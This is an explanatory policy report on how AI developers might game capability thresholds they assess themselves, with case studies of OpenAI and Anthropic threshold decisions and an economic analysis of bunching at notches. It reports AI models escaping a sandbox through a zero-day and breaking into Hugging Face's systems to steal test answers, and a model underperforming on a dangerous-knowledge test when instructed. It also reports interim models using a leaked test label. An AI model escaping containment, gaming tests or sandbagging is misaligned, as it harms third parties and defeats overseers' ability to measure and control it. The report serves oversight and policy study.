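# Preventing AI developers from gaming capability thresholds they assess themselves

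## How developers assess their own models against capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, certain protections must be in place before the developer releases it or trains it further.

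The first frontier AI safety policy dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025 twelve had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

The developer that sets a capability threshold usually also runs the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether the model has crossed it. Crossing the threshold can delay a product and make it more expensive to run. Developers therefore have a reason to run weak tests, to let a model underperform on them, or to build a model that stays just under the threshold.

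### One decision from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a document of test results, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company judged the model's biological capabilities. The company's framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model is "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones.

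A **threat model** describes who might do harm with the AI model, by what route, and where they would get stuck without it. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices get stuck on laboratory work, especially the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench, and that experts get stuck on ideas for new pathogens and their design. It held a two-day workshop on the Critical level with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It keeps its detailed scenarios private because they could help an attacker, though it showed those for the High level to a few trusted outsiders. OpenAI alone chooses the bottlenecks, and every later step depends on that choice, so the tests measure the wrong thing if real attackers get stuck somewhere else.

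**Choice of tests.** For the High threshold, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory troubleshooting and know-how. For the Critical threshold, it retired two of its three old tests and added three new ones built on unpublished experimental data. OpenAI had started on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and it also published Astra's results on the retired tests, both of which were below the old cutoffs. This lessens the suspicion that it changed the tests to get a particular result. One retired test asked which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Some interim versions of Astra had used a label in the test software to work out how many right answers to expect. Astra scored 0% on this test, against 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The leak doesn't explain the drop, because it should raise scores.

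**Elicitation** means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). For the Critical tests it also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI again decided how much effort to make and when to stop. It rightly calls its results a lower bound, because the model can do at least what it did in the tests and might do more with further elicitation.

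Developers also have to choose how to score refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63.33% right, well short of the 80% mark, but it also refused many questions, and a refusal may hide knowledge. OpenAI took the cautious option of counting refusals as successes, which raises the score to 90.00%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions, which would put the score for the same answers at about 86% (38 right out of 44 attempted). Either method puts Astra above the 80% mark. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Maria Federica Martino Lena, 2026) points out that this is a decision about whether to risk overstating a capability or missing it, and that the system card does not distinguish it from a technical decision.

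The cutoff scores are less firmly grounded than their decimal places suggest. Most of the cutoffs for High come from human experts' scores on the same questions. For three of the four Critical tests, OpenAI acknowledges that setting a cutoff is "difficult", and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case.

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for High capability. OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the results reveal little. No formula converts these results into a classification, so OpenAI relied on expert judgement. It treated Astra as High as a precaution and noted that further laboratory studies might change that decision.

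Astra fell short on all four current Critical tests. It scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, 0.45 against 0.75, and, on a test where lower is better, 12.58 against 9.40. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. A developer's finding that a model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out. All four tests are stand-ins for the real danger, and one uses viruses that infect only bacteria.

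The rule-out let OpenAI keep its High-level protections in biology: refusals, blocked outputs and banned accounts. The company's leadership decided whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for launch, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

For cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met that level. Working without human guidance, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. But the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. A developer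 that wanted to rule out the Critical level could have made a case for doing so from the same evidence.

The crossing had a price. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, paused internal work that fell short of its new security controls, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. (It had also stopped some training for two weeks after an incident in which its agents, during a cyber test, broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. That pause was a response to the incident and not to the threshold.)

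### What the law requires in December 2026

Until recently all of this was voluntary. Four legal regimes now bear on it.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Large developers publish a framework, including how they define and assess thresholds, and comply with it |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely the same duties as California |
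| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The same template, plus a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforceable by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | Developers manage systemic risk; those who sign the Code define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares the three state laws in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heavier duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Illinois's governor signed the newest law on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). In Europe, signing the Code is voluntary and creates a presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The EU's AI Office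 can also demand documents and run its own evaluations, so it could in principle retest a model that its developer has judged to be below a capability threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The law binds a large developer to its own risk management document, including the thresholds it uses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes a gap in the law, which covers reporting but gives the state no say over whether a model is released.

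Developers therefore still choose how high to set the thresholds, which tests count, how hard to test, and whether to give outsiders access before release. Martino Lena recounts, for example, that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before launch. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Standardised external audits did not yet exist when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was published in February.

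### How much the frameworks promise

If the law holds a company to its own commitments, those commitments need to be checkable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tested this for all twelve published frameworks. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Two researchers gave each framework an initial score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

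The study first appeared in December 2025. In its 2026 revision, Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scores lowest at 8%, and the median score is 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve companies would score 54%.

The scoring standard is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what it should. The team scored only documents, so a company can score well by promising much more than it delivers, or badly because it has documented little of its good practice. A framework could also earn full marks for having a threshold that is far too high to catch anything. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42, as disclosed in the study.

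The finding that companies' wording is vague depends less on the exact scores, because it is based on quoted text. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating thresholds in numbers. Many use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Five scored zero on explaining why their elicitation would match what a real attacker could do. None promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

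Revisions to the thresholds make self-assessments harder to judge. Google DeepMind's second framework defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research; the third replaces that figure with "substantially accelerating". xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft and dropped them from the final version of August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, a model whose cyber results exceeded the draft's figures. Neither change proves gaming, since companies do learn that a number was badly chosen. But without a published reason, an outsider can't tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or weakening a commitment. A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, as SB 53 does, gives them another reason to keep the wording vague.

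### Three forms of gaming, and what isn't gaming

Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little effort, by accident or on purpose, so that the score understates what the model can do. In Astra's browser test, for example, the model could use up to 64 helper agents and took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, on a build that turned out to lack some security protections. A tester who ended the test after a day would have recorded a failure.

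Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it on its own. In one experiment, OpenAI researchers told the model Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% even though it still had the knowledge. The experiment tested whether Astra could underperform on request, and is not evidence that it sandbagged in the threshold tests.

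In the third form, threshold engineering, a developer changes the thing being measured rather than the test score. It designs a model, a training run or a company to fall just outside a rule while keeping the properties the rule was meant to cover. The clearest example would be a company that ends a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations because the state laws start at 10^26.

The same act can be innocent or criminal depending on the rule and on what people knew. Lawful avoidance follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, as the shortened training run does, unless another rule forbids it. Unlawful evasion breaks the rule and usually conceals it, as when a company knowingly reports a false score. Motivated reasoning falls in between. A team that badly wants to launch stops looking once it gets a convenient result, and sincerely believes that its testing was thorough. Honest error isn't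 biased toward a convenient result. For example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had configured the test wrongly. In a plain disagreement, competent people read the same evidence but differ on whether "many" hardened systems means two or twenty.

Outsiders can't tell from a low score whether the cause was avoidance, evasion, wishful thinking or a mistake, but the remedies differ. Better-drafted rules help against avoidance, and penalties help against evasion. A second tester with no stake in the launch will do more against wishful thinking and mistakes than rules or penalties will.

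### When gaming pays

The economics of crime offers a simple test. Gaming is deterred when

p × F > G

where p is the probability of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from gaming compared with honest testing.

Detection requires an enforcer to notice a doubtful claim that a model is below a capability threshold and then prove that the claim was more than a mistake. If the enforcer notices half of all cases and can prove a fifth of those, the probability of detection, p, is 0.1. Counting only the fine, the penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation. A company at the law's $500 million annual revenue cutoff takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even if detection were certain, a single fine would outweigh only a gain of less than a day's revenue.

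The gain from judging a model to be below a threshold is harder to estimate, because crossing a threshold also has benefits. Crossing one brings delays, extra security, monitoring and safeguards that interrupt legitimate customers' work. Competitors may avoid all of this if they judge their own models more leniently. But dangerous capabilities are often impressive. OpenAI presented Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and, in the next sentence, as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reported the launch under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Candour also has value. OpenAI announced its August doubts about Astra before it had finished testing, and gave transparency with the public as its reason. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public ratings, particularly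 where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

A developer may gain little from understating a model's capability, or even lose by it, and so may be tempted to overstate it instead. This probably varies by field. Defenders pay for skill at finding software flaws. Nobody pays for help that lets a novice work with a known pathogen, although the underlying knowledge of biology may be worth a lot to drug companies. An enforcer should expect developers to be most tempted to rule out a capability when it is hard to sell and the safeguards are expensive.

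The condition leaves out reputation and attitude to risk. If exposure also does damage worth R to the company's reputation, the left side becomes p × (F + R), and for a well-known company R may be far larger than any fine. A cautious board will avoid a small chance of disaster even when gaming has the better expected outcome, while a company that fears falling behind for good may game the threshold even when the expected outcome is worse. The formula also treats a company as one person, although the engineer who sets up a test neither pays the fine nor collects the gain. Finally, it assumes that somebody is weighing the gain against the risk. A team that has convinced itself of a rule-out believes it has nothing to hide, so a bigger fine won't change its conclusion, though it might persuade management to pay for a second opinion.

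Enforcers can also penalize honest developers by mistake. Suppose a developer gains G by cheating and faces a fine F with probability p if it cheats and q if it is honest. The fine then deters cheating only if (p − q) × F > G, which is harder to satisfy than p × F > G, the condition when honest developers are never fined. Raising the fine does little good when enforcers can't tell cheating from honest error, and it has no deterrent effect if p and q are equal.

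## Three disputed threshold decisions in 2026

Two decisions at OpenAI and one at Anthropic show how hard it is to tell cheating from honest error, even when a company publishes its thresholds and much of its evidence. In each case, critics argued that the company had probably crossed a threshold in its own policy and had either not acted on it or not said so.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

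OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as High in this field if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

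Under a table in the framework, OpenAI must then have tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by deceiving its supervisors or sabotaging research. The dispute was about the misalignment safeguards.

In the table's safeguards column, the requirement doesn't depend on how autonomous the model is. But in the neighbouring column, which explains the risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get round its sandboxes and monitoring could weaken the company's control over every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

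GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the cutoffs on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Its clearest gain was on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and complete an entire attack. It succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did about as well as that model on the other two tests. The security firm Irregular tested it on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes success on the company's three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. OpenAI applied the level anyway, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

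OpenAI was less cautious about long-range autonomy. It had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench. It said that it did not yet have evidence that the model possessed the ability, and treated it as absent. So in cybersecurity, uncertainty led OpenAI to assume the capability, while in autonomy it led the company to assume the opposite. (Who should bear the burden of proof in a rule-out is a question for the rules on testing.)

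The system card also contains some evidence on the other side. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Neither observation shows that the model could run a harmful campaign unaided, which is roughly what the framework's definition requires, but both make it harder to excuse the lack of a proper test.

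OpenAI went ahead with the release. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document meant to show that its protections work. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

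The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53 (Beatrice Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune, 2026). The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It said that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity in them.

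OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Based on the framework's text alone, the Midas Project has the better argument. The safeguards column already contains one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, so OpenAI could have added another about autonomy but did not. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report. This suggests that the company should have written a report and defended the claim there, instead of using the claim to justify not writing one.

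OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The framework calls these safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address involves long-range autonomy. A second table makes the framework less clear, because its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report whenever a model is High or Critical in any field. Taken literally, that would cover every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, whether or not it was autonomous.

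All of this is consistent with a genuine drafting mistake, but also with a team that noticed the requirement shortly before launch and looked for a reading that would avoid it. Knowing how OpenAI's staff understood the requirement before they had a High model to release would settle the question, but the company has published nothing from that period that shows this. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

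### The Hugging Face incident and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two definitions. The first is that, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified what safeguards and security a Critical model needs.

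In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a locked-down test environment. They used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by researchers at Redwood Research and METR, summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

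This was unusually direct evidence, because the models had already carried out an attack on a real company without being asked.

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts said the attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have suitable safeguards before continuing development. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" put the models above the Critical threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

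Johnston also pointed out that the critics' case is weak on the phrase "of all severity levels". It may mean that a model has to produce exploits of every severity, up to those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. Johnston said it was unclear whether the exploits in the July attack would qualify. On a looser reading, exploits of any severity are enough. Even then, the first definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and a break-out from OpenAI's test environment followed by a break-in at one company hardly meets that requirement.

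However, the phrase appears only in the first definition. Under the second, the severity of the exploits doesn't matter and one campaign could be enough. The models chose their target and method themselves. On whether the attack was "novel", the framework gives operations "involving novel zero-days" as an example. The remaining question is whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, a term the definition doesn't explain. The critics have a stronger case under the second definition than under the first, which the public argument focused on.

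OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review, and the company later published that report. According to MINT Research, the outside investigators made their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It also said that Astra had not been involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that the company had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI repeated both definitions of Critical but did not explain why the attack met neither. It did not give a separate classification for the unreleased model, which critics had most wanted to know about.

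Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is also debatable, since it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. One could argue that a model that might be Critical hasn't reached the threshold, and the framework separately calls for additional safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. One could also argue that the new controls were the Critical standard OpenAI had promised to specify. But in February, OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient for classifying a model as High. If the same rule applied to Critical, the promise to halt applied too, at least until the standard existed.

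Later in August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were now approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It was also keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so by its own plan the rewrite came late or only just in time.

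The incident also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The models in the July attack had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. For Astra, OpenAI introduced monitors that read the model's reasoning during training, testing and other agentic use, and can alert a security team to interrupt the model. The February monitoring could only review a model's actions afterward.

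### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up research, including AI research. The fear is that models could help build better models in a feedback loop, so that new dangers arrive faster than people can prepare for them.

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, tied levels of capability to required protections and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. It lists three more versions by the end of May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, making five versions in less than five months.

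In April, when version 3.1 was in force, the danger that Anthropic described was a system that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of top researchers. The fields included energy, weapons and AI itself, according to the summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*. The July version contains a two-part test for dramatic acceleration, which Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out:

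1. Anthropic observes or expects that the capabilities of AI are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The April description is about what an AI system can do, but the July test is about how fast models are improving, which nobody can measure by testing a single model. Applying the July test requires a measure of progress, a baseline period and an explanation of the change, and Anthropic holds most of the data for all three.

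**The February report.** In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and relied instead on outside evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic's argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research would speed up greatly well before it was fully automated.

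Anyone could have miscounted the answer. The mistake favoured the convenient conclusion, but one error isn't enough to establish bias. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The reviewers recommended better surveys and more early-warning indicators of acceleration.

**The August report.** Anthropic's next risk report came in two versions and assessed the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the new policy took effect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the public version showed signs that research was accelerating. But the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", so the threshold had not been met.

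METR also saw a private version, which was less definite. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

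The 1.97 figure is Brinsa's account of one METR calculation and applies to one indicator. METR's main finding is broader and doesn't depend on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

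The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its doubts, a real fault in a report meant to tell outsiders how close the company was to a threshold. However, Anthropic gave the franker version to a reviewer that was free to publish its conclusions, which suggests the company wasn't trying to hide the crossing.

**The November assessment.** On the same day, METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main public measurement is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the study's figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), with the August figures.

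| Speed-up | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's central estimate in the private August report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one leading indicator in that report, according to Brinsa |
| 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of the AECI since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The AECI comparison under alternative choices of method |
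| 1.4 | The AECI comparison when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent speed-up look bigger than it is. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

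With so wide a range, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Brinsa explains that the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. A company can honestly report a best estimate below 2 even if a critic, just as honestly, reports that the threshold has probably been crossed.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period, and now rises by 21. Progress is now 2.1 times as fast as the average but only 1.75 times as fast as in the best period. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could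 exaggerate the later increase. However, if AI was already a substantial help during METR's baseline period, the true speed-up over unaided research is larger than METR's figure.

The second part of the test raises a similar problem. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace of progress has exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That doesn't meet the threshold if AI has to produce the whole doubling, but it does if AI only has to be the plausible main cause, which seems the more natural reading of "plausibly".

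Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it that the threshold had already been crossed. Outsiders can only partly check this conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact the study and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

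In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

The words "observes or expects" in the policy allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met without conceding that AI had already doubled the pace, or that its August statement was wrong. The same words also make the August decision harder to defend. If expected progress counts, Anthropic should have asked in August whether it expected to pass two soon, since its central estimate was just below two and rising. A rule that counts expectations needs to specify how far ahead the company must look, because otherwise the company can choose when it crosses the threshold.

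### Gaming, ambiguity or error

The public evidence does not prove deliberate gaming in any of these three cases. It does show that OpenAI released a model under an interpretation of its framework that it spelled out only at release. It also shows that OpenAI never explained publicly, in its July reply or its August announcement, why the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the Critical threshold, and that Anthropic told the public less about its uncertainty than it told METR.

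In all three decisions, the wording of a threshold also changed or needed clarifying while a model was close to the threshold. Such changes can be improvements, since a threshold written in 2023 or 2025 may not fit the models of 2026. Outsiders can judge a change better if the company applies both the old and the new wording to the model and publishes both results. OpenAI did something similar when it reported Astra's scores on the biology tests it had retired.

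The table lists the facts that would help distinguish the explanations. More than one can be true of the same case. For example, a company may find a real ambiguity and exploit it.

| Case | Explanation | Facts that would point to it | Are they public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gaming | Staff understood the misalignment safeguards as mandatory, then adopted a narrower reading to protect the launch | No |
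| | Ambiguity | The framework supports both readings, and OpenAI used the narrower one internally before it had a High model | The framework is public; earlier internal readings are not |
| | Measurement error | A direct test finds long-range autonomy that the proxy tests missed | No; OpenAI had no robust test |
| Hugging Face | Gaming | OpenAI's experts judged a model to be Critical, and managers withheld the classification to keep development going | No |
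| | Ambiguity | Experts who agree on what happened still disagree on "all severity levels", "many" or "hardened" | Yes, for "all severity levels" |
| | Measurement error | Tests before the attack rated the models below what they then did | In part; the High rating of GPT-5.6 Sol is public |
| Anthropic | Gaming | Someone removed the doubts from the public August report in order to avoid declaring a crossing | No; only the difference between the two versions is known |
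| | Ambiguity | Reasonable choices of baseline, or of how much AI must contribute, put the result on different sides of 2 | In part; the test is public, but much of the data is not |
| | Measurement error | Better data moves the July estimate clearly above 2 | In part; METR's ranges are public, but most of its key evidence is not |

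## Setting thresholds that are hard to stay just below

In the dispute over Anthropic's August report, the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered only because the company's policy attached consequences to the number 2. Economists call such a point a notch, because a small change in what a rule measures causes a jump in what someone must pay or do. At a kink, the burden starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. An income tax usually has kinks, since a higher rate applies only to the income above each bracket's limit. If the higher rate applied to the whole income, each limit would be a notch, and someone who earned slightly more could have less left after tax.

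People and companies near a notch have a reason to stop just short of it. If many do, there is an excess just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, and a shortage just above it. Bunching shows how strongly people respond to a rule, even if nobody can prove what any one of them did.

### How economists measure bunching

Suppose a law imposes duties that cost $5 million a year on every company with revenue above $500 million, and each extra dollar of revenue brings 20 cents of profit. A company with revenue of $510 million earns $2 million more from its business than it would at $500 million, but after the cost of the duties it is $3 million worse off. It breaks even only at $525 million, where the extra $25 million of revenue brings enough profit to cover the duties. No company that understood the law and could control its revenue would choose revenue between $500 million and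 $525 million. Economists call this the dominated range.

To estimate the bunching, an economist sorts the companies into revenue bands, sets aside the bands near the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the gap gives an estimate of how many companies each omitted band would contain without the law. The excess is the actual count minus that estimate. The invented figures below illustrate this.

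| Revenue | Companies expected from the curve | Actual companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $475–500 million | 40 | 61 | +21 |
| $500–525 million | 38 | 19 | −19 |
| $525–550 million | 36 | 34 | −2 |

There are 21 more companies below the threshold than the curve predicts and 21 fewer above it, as expected if companies moved down and none closed. The curve predicts 40 companies per $25 million of revenue just below the threshold, so an excess of 21 implies an average reduction in revenue of about $13 million (21 ÷ 40 × 25).

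But 19 companies are still in the dominated range, half the number the curve predicts. Perhaps they don't know about the law, or can't adjust their revenue in time. If half the companies don't respond for reasons like these, the others must be adjusting their revenue by roughly $26 million, about twice the average.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed this correction. They also give a formula for the dominated range when a tax rate jumps from t to t + Δt at an income of z and applies to the whole income:

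width of the dominated range = Δt × z ÷ (1 − t − Δt)

If the rate rose from 5% to 7.5% at 300,000 rupees, for example, the range would be about 8,100 rupees wide.

The estimate depends on the shape of the curve and on how many bands the economist leaves out. Round numbers also complicate the estimate, because people like to report them and lawmakers like to use them as thresholds. Almost 60% of the self-employed taxpayers in Kleven and Waseem's data reported incomes in even thousands. Kleven and Waseem therefore compared the bunching at notches with the bunching at similar round numbers without one.

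### Bunching at real thresholds

Pakistan's income tax applied each bracket's rate to the taxpayer's whole income, so the tax owed jumped at each bracket boundary, or "notch". Kleven and Waseem studied all the personal returns filed over three years, about a million a year. Self-employed people bunched sharply below the notches, and more so where the jump in tax was bigger. Even so, among people with incomes just above a notch, who would have had more left after tax if they had earned less, 50 to 80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners didn't move below it. Taxpayers who had filed before were less likely to make this mistake. A large AI company has lawyers who read the rules closely, so it would probably respond more strongly to a threshold than these taxpayers did.

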